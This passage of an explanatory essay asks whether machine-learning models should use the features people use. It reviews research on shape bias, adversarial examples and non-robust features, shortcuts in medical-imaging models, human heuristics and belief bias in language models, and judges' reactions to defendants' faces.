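An importance map also shows only which parts of an image a network uses, not which features within them. A person and a network may both rely on a cat's head, though the person uses its outline and the network uses its fur. In the pneumonia example, a human importance map would discourage a detector from using a metal token near the edge of the film. But most other regions can also be used to identify the hospital, so a detector that used only the lungs, as a radiologist would, might still have learned to predict pneumonia from the hospital.

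### Does a preference for shape help?

Interest in training networks to rely on shape grew out of the cue-conflict test. The researchers who designed it also trained a network on ImageNet pictures with altered textures. That network relied more on shape and classified images more accurately under many kinds of distortion. A natural conclusion was that using shape had made it more robust.

However, training on images with altered textures not only makes texture a poor guide to the label but also exposes the network to a much wider variety of pictures. That variety could make the network less sensitive to noise or blur whether or not it prefers shape. To separate these explanations, researchers need to increase the preference for shape without adding the same variety. Later work along these lines has not found that a preference for shape reliably predicts robustness, so the altered textures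 may have helped for other reasons.

The preference for shape can also be easy to lose. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, the network trained on images with altered textures lost it easily. Even if the preference does protect a model, further training on data that contain a shortcut may remove it.

### When better models look less human

If human-likeness and good generalisation were closely linked, the usual ways of improving models should make them more human-like. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found the opposite for judgments of image quality. They used a public collection of vision transformers trained under many different settings, and 25 pictures altered by 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. People had rated how bad each distortion looked. The team measured how far each distortion moved a picture in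 a model's representation, then checked whether the distortions that moved it furthest were also the ones people rated worst.

Larger models matched people less well, and so did models shown the same images more times. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference if the total number of viewings stayed the same. Regularisation, which discourages overfitting, and stronger data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, also reduced the match. More accurate models were consistently less human-like.

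These results suggest that augmentation and regularisation, which developers use to help models generalise, can make models less human-like. But Hernández-Cámara and colleagues didn't measure robustness. Their measure of human-likeness may also penalise models for ignoring noise. A person asked to rate the quality of a noisy photograph of a dog will notice the noise, but a classifier should represent the picture as a dog regardless. The better it does this, the less its representation will reflect the noise the person sees.

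A model can be human-like in one respect and not in another. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied how easily people could understand the features that six vision transformers had learned. Models that agreed with people about broad categories tended to have more understandable features, but agreement about fine perceptual differences did not predict how understandable the features were. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but a single score for "human-likeness" would not show this difference.

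Some models are robust, in at least one sense, without classifying images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which makes their answers more stable when someone changes an image very slightly. They generated 1,008 images that two of the four classifiers labeled differently. For example, one might label an image a lion and another a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

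The average had to be about 50% because two classifiers gave opposite answers to every image, so one of them always matched the person. The informative result is that none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers not used to make the images. These matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were designed to be difficult for this type of model, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But people mostly agreed about what they saw, so the images weren't simply unrecognisable.

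### Which judgments, and for which task?

Sundaram and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, also retrained existing models, but on a different kind of human judgment. Participants saw a picture and two variations of it, and chose the variation that looked more like the original. The pictures in each set usually showed the same sort of thing but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The team kept only the sets on which all participants agreed.

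After this training, models were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons and at estimating depth in 27 of 36. They were also better at finding a particular item of clothing in a large collection of photographs. But they generally became worse at classifying images in standard natural-image datasets, the kind of task AligNet usually helped with.

The number of human judgments doesn't explain these gains. When Sundaram and colleagues instead used the same number of odd-one-out choices from THINGS, counting and clothing retrieval got worse overall. THINGS choices mostly reflect what kind of thing an object is, which helps little with counting. The judgments that did help often compared pictures with different numbers of objects, and the researchers suspect this is why the models learned to count better. With longer training on those judgments, clothing retrieval improved quickly and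 then declined, though it stayed above its original level.

They also suggest why the same judgments made classification worse. People rated pictures as similar if they looked alike, but some tasks require a model to separate things that look alike, such as two closely related species of bird. For those tasks, the model needs the small differences that training on overall similarity teaches it to ignore.

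## What about predictive features that people cannot see?

People can only judge pictures by what they notice, such as the outline of a dog or the number of objects. Pictures also contain patterns that people don't see but that help a network classify them. A model that meets the human-likeness criterion can't use these patterns, however well they predict the label.

Researchers found predictive features that people cannot see while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model go wrong. In a famous case that Buckner reproduces, a network recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make such mistakes because they use patterns that predict the label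 in new pictures as well as in training pictures. Many researchers had assumed that the networks had learned random noise in their training pictures.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than zero,

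E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all pictures. This means that f tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. The feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the most harmful change allowed to each picture. For some γ greater than zero,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is any change within a fixed limit, usually one small enough that people would still give the picture the same label. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

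A faint pattern spread over many pixels can easily be useful without being robust. Suppose f multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.0002 or −0.0002 and adds the results, and the average of y · f(x) is 0.6. An adversary who raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel by one level out of 256 can shift the total by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. The average then falls to −1.4, so the feature predicts the wrong animal, though the picture looks the same. The shape of an animal's ears depends on much larger differences in brightness, so this adversary could hardly affect it.

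If a faint pattern predicts "cat" as well as pointed ears do, ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer the ears.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

If non-robust features predict the label, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used the new class as the label. A picture that clearly shows a cat might now have the label "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

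The new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, although about nine in ten of its training labels would have looked wrong to a person. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures got 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a network trained on the altered pictures got 87.9%, and one trained on the originals got 96.6%.

Visible features may have contributed a little, because altering a cat to fool a network could also make it look very slightly more like a ship. The team ran a second version in which they altered and relabeled every image as the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dog". A network that learned from visible features would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on these images got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version. When the team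 repeated the CIFAR-10 test with alterations designed to fool a robust network, which contain little non-robust information about the new class, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

The features were also somewhat predictive on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of pictures that differ somewhat from the originals, so they were evidently not just accidents of one set of photographs. The network trained with random labels got 55% of the new pictures right, and the one trained with shifted labels got 44%.

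### Taking the invisible features away

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started with a robust network, one trained on pictures altered to fool it (adversarial training). For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network represented the two in nearly the same way. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Features the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

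They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network, which keeps the non-robust features. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, before and after an adversary altered them.

| Training method and pictures | Unaltered test pictures | Altered test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% |
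| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% |

Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when the pictures contained few non-robust features. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the data, not the training method. But accuracy fell to 21.85% when the adversary could make changes twice as large. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell by about ten points. The missing features may explain some of that loss, but the rebuilt pictures also looked unlike ordinary photographs, which could have made them worse for training.

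The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If several networks learn the same faint patterns, changing those patterns will mislead all of them. In the team's tests, the types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples. But the researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

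Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to a picture are too small to matter. Non-robust features are fragile by that standard, but this doesn't make them shortcuts in every setting. An adversary chooses the worst possible change, whereas the changes that come with a new camera or hospital aren't chosen to fool the model. A feature might therefore still predict well at a new hospital even if it fails under attack. A developer who expects attacks has a good reason to avoid non-robust features. Other developers would need to test whether these features fail under ordinary changes.

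### How alien are these features?

One reply is that the features are useful only for a narrow kind of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rebuilt pictures using three methods that don't need labels: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original pictures.

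On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, including ordinary training with labels. Non-robust features worked well with labels but fell to 31% under the least favourable method. Li and colleagues call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts" because they work for one way of learning but not for others. They propose that a truly useful feature should work for many ways of learning, as the features people use do.

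This is a reason to doubt that non-robust features capture much about what a cat is, but they may still predict the label "cat", which is all a classifier needs. The robust features also did worse than the earlier experiment suggested. When Li and colleagues trained a network on them without labels and used a stronger attack, accuracy on the attacked pictures fell as low as 0.23%. Removing the invisible features from the data is therefore not enough to make every kind of model robust.

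Another possibility is that some of the features are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that a network may respond to a small fragment of a feature people use, such as part of a cat's whiskers. The fragment means nothing to a person who sees it alone, and a tiny change can disrupt it.

They tested this by combining the two experiments, training networks on the relabelled pictures, where mainly non-robust features were useful, and testing them on rebuilt pictures, where only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than chance. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, networks trained with random labels got 24% to 31% right. Those trained with shifted labels still got 22% to 24%, even though learning from visible features would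 lower their scores. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks got 21% to 23% with random labels and only 11% to 14% with shifted ones. At least some non-robust features are therefore related to features people use, but these results don't show that most of them are.

### Can the same changes mislead people?

The features would also be less alien if people were somewhat sensitive to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, so that the alterations would involve details people could see. Then 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by visual noise, and chose between two labels.

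In the most revealing condition, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance. Reduced clarity alone can't easily explain this, because an unclear aeroplane is no more like a dog than a cat. When the right label was available, the alterations also caused more mistakes than the same alterations turned upside down. But the alterations were large enough to be visible on the screen, and people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

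Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, people saw two versions of a picture of something else, such as an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like one. At other times they chose the more truck-like version, so the researchers could check that they weren't just choosing whichever picture looked more distorted.

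Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people agreed with the networks' choice of version 52% of the time. A network that the team had not used to make the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was reliable across several hundred participants but tiny, at about two percentage points above chance.

Experiments with more obvious alterations have produced conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone report that people can often guess how a machine will label an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and to the limited choice of labels. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for these and other details.

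So "invisible" is partly a matter of degree. People can be slightly sensitive to a pattern without relying on it to recognise anything. A 52% preference between two omelettes, for example, doesn't mean that people would call either one a cat. If the human-likeness criterion allowed every feature to which people are measurably sensitive, it would allow many of the features it was supposed to exclude.

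### Lens flares and migraines

Goodman's riddle about green and grue left open whether features that seem unnatural to people might still be good guides to new cases. Non-robust features look like a real example. Buckner accepts that they are more than noise, but warns that they may not be properties of the things in the pictures. They could instead be artefacts, patterns that the method of observation introduces.

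An artefact can predict things very well. The bright spots of a lens flare contain information about where the sun is, but they are not objects in the scene, and their shape depends on the lens. Buckner recalls a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. He had them nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

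His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If someone adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the total overshoots near the jump by about 9% of the jump's size. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. Whether the overshoot is useful depends on what a person wants to know, because it reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there.

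A predictive feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand why a mating display works. We can't distinguish the contrasts from an artefact such as a lens flare by predictive accuracy, because both can predict well.

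Buckner therefore wants a theory of artefacts for neural networks, which would classify the features networks find and trace how each type arises. Engineers have already done this for one kind of artefact, the faint checkerboard patterns that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. They traced the patterns to the way the networks enlarged images, then found ways to reduce them.

He also recommends triangulation, or asking the same question with several quite different methods. A pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Experiments by Li and colleagues can serve as such a test. The researchers found that adversarial examples transferred well between three types of network trained with labels, but poorly to networks trained in other ways. The features therefore don't depend much on the network's design, but do seem to depend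 on how it learns. That makes them somewhat more likely to be artefacts, though it could also be that only some methods can detect a real feature.

The last test Buckner suggests is intervention. If changing a feature produces the expected effect in the world, the feature is probably not an artefact. Taking medicine for a migraine, by contrast, changes nothing in the forest. Suppose a network predicts how proteins fold from a pattern that no scientist understands. If scientists could also use the pattern to make a protein fold differently, they would have good evidence that it was real. He thinks that requiring a successful intervention might be too strict for some sciences, where researchers may have to settle for patterns that hold in many different situations.

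### Pain that X-rays seemed not to explain

It is hard to say what an altered photograph of a cat shows, apart from what people see in it. Medicine is a clearer test, because a patient's condition doesn't depend on what a doctor notices.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Black patients and patients with lower incomes tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Some people therefore wondered whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Alternatively, the scale might have missed something in the knee.

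Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, instead of the grade that radiologists gave. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the method. The team trained the network on X-rays from 2,877 people and checked it on X-rays from another 1,295. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

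According to slides from the National Academies, the difference in reported pain between Black patients and others was 9% smaller after comparing patients with the same standard grade, and 43% smaller after comparing patients with the same network score. The network's score also explained 2.0 times as much of the pain gap between income groups as the standard grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

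According to the slides, if a knee X-ray predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. This matters for treatment because doctors use severity to help decide who should have surgery. Among patients with severe pain, using the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery.

A model trained to copy the radiologists' grades couldn't have done this. This model's labels came from patients, who know best how much their knees hurt. Matching the features that experts use would have made the model worse at this task.

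### Reading race from an X-ray

Other invisible features have worried doctors. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) studied whether networks could tell patients' self-reported race from a scan. Experts can't do this, and radiologists generally don't know a patient's race or use it to read a scan.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), the study's preprint, reports that networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The X-rays came from three large collections, and the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. Networks could also recognise race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

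The team looked for an ordinary explanation and didn't find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, breast density gave 0.54, and the diseases recorded for a patient gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the chest X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. When the team divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one of them hardly changed the result, and a single square from the top row was almost enough to identify race. Networks could even recognise race after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell it was an X-ray.

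The team treats race as a social category, and this result doesn't show that it is biological. They acknowledge that many small differences between patients, or in how hospitals take the images, might combine to reveal a patient's race. The result doesn't hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks learned to predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and did so at other hospitals too. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well. These predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients.

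Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict race. The retrained network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the frozen layers contained information about race. But the test doesn't show that the original network used this information in its diagnoses, because the retrained layer could have used features that the original last layer did not.

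### Why one looks like discovery and the other like danger

Experts cannot see the signs of knee pain or the signs of race, but both are useful for prediction. The human-likeness criterion would rule out both, though doctors have good reason to want a model to use the signs of pain and not those of race.

One difference is how the feature relates to what the doctor wants to know. Knee damage can cause pain, and a surgeon may be able to treat the damage. A patient's race is not a sign of lung disease, though it may predict what doctors write in the medical records. Suppose 10% of Black patients and 10% of white patients have a disease, but doctors have recorded it in only 6% of the Black patients. A network that can recognise race will match the records better if it lowers its estimates for Black patients. If doctors at other hospitals miss cases in the same way, the model will pass an out-of-distribution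 test there even though it repeats the doctors' mistakes.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a network used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to notice. They also doubt that developers could remove information about race from the images, because only severe damage to the images stopped the networks from recognising it. They recommend checking results separately for each racial group and training models to make those results more equal.

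Black patients reported more pain, so the two studies also raise the possibility that the network recognised race and gave them higher pain scores without finding anything wrong with their knees. Using its scores would then reduce the unexplained difference between the groups, just as the knee study found. The knee model worked better when its training data included a diverse range of patients, but that fits either explanation. The network may have needed X-rays from Black patients to learn signs of damage that are more common among them, or to learn that their X-rays went with more pain.

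There is some evidence against the worry. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier study, apparently this one, in which a model that predicted arthritis severity from knee X-rays could not identify patients' race. That is less reassuring now that other networks have identified race from hand X-rays with an AUC of about 0.9. Comparing patients of the same race would be a stronger check, since a score that only reflected race couldn't predict which of them had more pain. Buckner's test of intervention would be stronger still. If patients with high scores but low standard grades had less pain after surgery than similar patients who didn't have surgery, the score would probably reflect something real in the knee.

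### Looking for shortcuts nobody can see

Developers usually have to judge a feature before they know what it is. Testing at another hospital exposed shortcuts in the pneumonia detectors that Zech and colleagues studied, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) describes such shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors. Developers had often taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of other patients from another, so a model could get most answers right by recognising the source. Some of these shortcuts also worked on outside data.

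Covering parts of an image can reveal whether a model uses areas that have nothing to do with the disease. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested this on several kinds of medical image. The accuracy of networks on masked chest X-rays gave strong evidence of shortcuts. Accuracy gave no such evidence for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors look for in photographs of the back of the eye. An importance map couldn't show whether the network used a shortcut, because the network might use the wrong feature within the right area. An invisible feature that overlaps with the disease is especially easy to miss.

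A more direct approach is to change one thing in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a model that edits chest X-rays so that developers can find and correct shortcuts. According to its introduction, networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from an X-ray. Because an enlarged heart is more common in older people, a network might diagnose one partly from signs of age. If a developer could make the patient look older without changing the size of the heart, a rise in the estimated probability of an enlarged heart would expose the shortcut.

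This works only if the edit changes nothing else that the network can detect. An editing model may leave faint marks, as early image generators left checkerboard patterns, and a person checking the edited X-ray might not see them. The developer would also need to test edits that leave the patient's apparent age and heart unchanged. If those edits raised the estimate too, the network would probably be responding to the marks.

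## Are people's own shortcuts worth copying?

People miss some useful features and rely on others that mislead them, so a model can use exactly the features a person would and still get the answer wrong. How often this happens depends on how good people's shortcuts are, which psychologists have argued about for decades. Many have treated mental shortcuts, or heuristics, as a source of error, but Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, calculation and time.

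### When one reason is enough

The best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for choosing between two options. Suppose someone wants to know which of two towns has more people, and can check whether each has a university, a top-division football team and an airport. Each of these cues has a validity, which is how often it points to the right answer when only one of the towns has it:

validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

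If ten pairs of towns each include exactly one town with a university, and that town is the larger one in nine of them, the university cue has a validity of 0.9. Suppose the football team cue has a validity of 0.8 and the airport cue 0.7. Take-the-best starts with the most valid cue, the university. If only one town has a university, the rule picks that town as the larger and stops. If both or neither have one, it checks for a football team, then an airport, and guesses if no cue separates the towns. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) calls this a "one-reason" rule because a single cue settles each choice.

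Suppose town A has only a university, while town B has a football team and an airport. Take-the-best picks A. Tallying, another heuristic, counts the cues and picks B by two to one. Linear regression assigns each cue a weight and adds them up. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, A wins by 4 to 3. With those weights, regression always agrees with take-the-best, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. If the true weights are 4, 3 and 2, B should win by 5 to 4, so take-the-best gets this pair wrong.

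Even so, take-the-best did better on average than multiple regression across 20 sets of data from fields such as economics, health and biology, as *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018) recounts. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain such results by dividing a rule's expected error into parts:

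expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the rule is on average, across all the training samples it might have had. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. No rule can remove the noise. Suppose that with 20 examples, a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a flexible rule has no bias but a variance of 9. Ignoring noise, the simple rule's squared error is 5 (2² + 1) and the flexible rule's is 9 (0² + 9). Variance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so with 200 examples the flexible rule has the lower error, about 0.9 compared with 4.1.

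Take-the-best has low variance partly because it has little to estimate. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) notes that a cue's validity depends only on how that cue relates to the outcome, not on how the cues vary together. With ten cues, regression must also account for 45 relationships between pairs of cues. But very small samples can mislead take-the-best too. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that a cue that was right the only time it was used has a validity of 1, the same as a cue that was right 150 times out of 150. A Bayesian version of the formula lowers these validities to about 0.67 and 0.99.

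Take-the-best should do well when examples are scarce, when one cue outweighs the others or the cues largely repeat each other, and when the cues stay as valid in new cases as in old ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton call the study of which environments suit which rules "ecological rationality." Take-the-best has an advantage over regression, but in later simulations it did well without doing noticeably better than decision trees and other learning algorithms.

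These results support ignoring some information, but they don't show that people choose the right information to keep. Take-the-best uses whatever cues it is given and ranks them by past success. In the photographs of cows and camels, where the background predicted the animal better than its shape did, the rule would check the background first. Whenever one picture showed grass and the other sand, it would decide from the background alone.

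### Arguments with believable conclusions

Logic provides a clear standard for judging one human shortcut, the content effect. This is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. People are reluctant to accept the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" because they know that whales don't walk. But the argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. People are more willing to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since weeds need water too.

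*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. It cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In the paper's own tests, both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. The models also tended to be more confident on problems people answered faster.

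Familiar content can also help. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. In one study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even mathematicians got fewer than half of such abstract problems right. People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules.

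Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models might have acquired the effect by copying bad arguments from human writing, or by learning, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. Under the second explanation, the shortcut seems sensible in everyday life, where people generally care more about whether a claim is true than whether it follows from two premises. But it becomes an error when someone asks whether an argument is valid.

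Newer models can largely avoid the error. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. When it answered directly, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 97% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 91% when it was plausible. The two gaps averaged about 21 percentage points, but only 1.4 points when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

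They also looked inside the models for the cause. They averaged a model's internal activity when it was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". This gave a direction in the model's internal space that represented validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, and the two were quite similar. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity could change its answer about whether an argument was valid. The models therefore seem to partly confuse the two concepts, not just repeat bad arguments from their training data.

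*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right at least 99% of the time, and their accuracy differed by less than two points depending on whether belief and logic agreed. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B did 46.9 points better when belief and logic agreed. But a gap that large can arise without any belief bias, because the researchers grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. As a result, most of the items where belief and logic agreed were invalid arguments, and most of the others were valid. A program that answered "invalid" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 84% of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent belief bias may come from a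 tendency to answer "invalid".

Reasoning in writing doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote out what looked like logical steps but justified the answer that matched their beliefs. Still, the best models are now much less human-like on this task than those of 2022, which makes them better at it.

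### What judges see in a face

Judges are supposed to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial based on the risk the defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used machine learning to find out what else affects the decision. They collected 51,751 cases from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. Using part of these data, they trained two models to predict whether the judge would jail the defendant. One used facts such as the charge, age and criminal record, and the other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot.

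The two models together reached an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone reached 0.625. Measured from chance (0.5), the mug shot alone had about 45% of the models' predictive power (0.125 out of 0.280). Measured by the share of variation explained, the figure is 27%. Judges jailed 23% of defendants overall. The detention rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated most likely to lead to jail and the quarter it rated least likely. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

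Age, sex, race, skin colour and ratings of how trustworthy or attractive a face looked explained only about a fifth of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else it was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible, except that the network gave one a higher chance of detention. They paid people to guess which was which and told them the answers. People did only slightly better than chance at first but were eventually right almost 70% of the time, and many of them said the difference was that one face looked better groomed. In a second round, which kept grooming constant, the difference was that one face looked heavier or rounder. Judges released the best-groomed quarter of defendants more often than the worst-groomed quarter, by 5.5 percentage points, and the quarter with the heaviest faces more often than the quarter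 with the least heavy, by 7 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether well-groomed defendants really are less risky by comparing how strongly judges responded to faces with how strongly they responded to the predicted risk of rearrest. If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, the risk of rearrest should rise by about 1.14 for each one-unit increase in the network's score. Among released defendants, it rose by 0.61. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but the link between face and risk would have to be almost five times as strong among them as among released defendants to make up the difference. Rearrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police decide whom to arrest. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

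In a separate experiment, members of the public decided whether to detain defendants after seeing a criminal record beside a face that the researchers had randomly altered. Like the judges, they were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced, so the shortcut isn't limited to judges in one county.

A model that copied these judges would use the features that people use, and would probably jail some people for looking untidy. Raters who prefer long or agreeable answers can pass on their shortcuts to language models in a similar way. The human-likeness criterion is also ambiguous, because "the features people use" could mean the features people list when asked or the features found by studying decisions. In this study, public defenders and legal aid staff who worked with the courts didn't know about the two features. A developer who asked them what judges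 look at would therefore not hear about grooming, but would find it by studying the judges' decisions.

### Stereotypes that keep working

Judges' reactions to faces might be poor predictors, but other human shortcuts predict well and still do harm. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models can learn stereotypes from how often words appear together, even if no text states the stereotype. If "philosopher" appears more often with male names, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man.

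Suppose a recruitment site uses a program to sort people's biographies by occupation. Of 100 surgeons, 80 are men, and of 100 nurses, 90 are women. A program that looks only at whether a biography uses "he" or "she" will label 170 of the 200 correctly, or 85%. It will also label all 20 women surgeons as nurses, so a hospital searching the site for surgeons won't find them. The program will probably do about as well next year or in another city, because the mix of men and women in a profession changes slowly. A person skimming the biographies might use the same shortcut.

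A toxicity filter, which hides abusive comments, can go wrong in the same way. If 30% of comments that mention gay people are abusive, compared with 5% of other comments, the word "gay" is evidence of abuse, and the filter may learn to use it. It may then hide a comment in which a gay man says he had a nice weekend. The correlation will last as long as people keep abusing gay people online, and a moderator in a hurry might rely on it too.

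The cow classifier failed when the background changed, but these programs can pass both a test on new data and a comparison with people. Someone has to check the results for women surgeons or gay commenters separately and decide that the harm matters. So it makes sense that Bell and Wang list harmfulness and human-likeness as separate reasons for rejecting a correlation.

Current models don't always share the stereotypes in their training text. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine language models ethical dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes. All nine were biased, but in different directions. The open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly.

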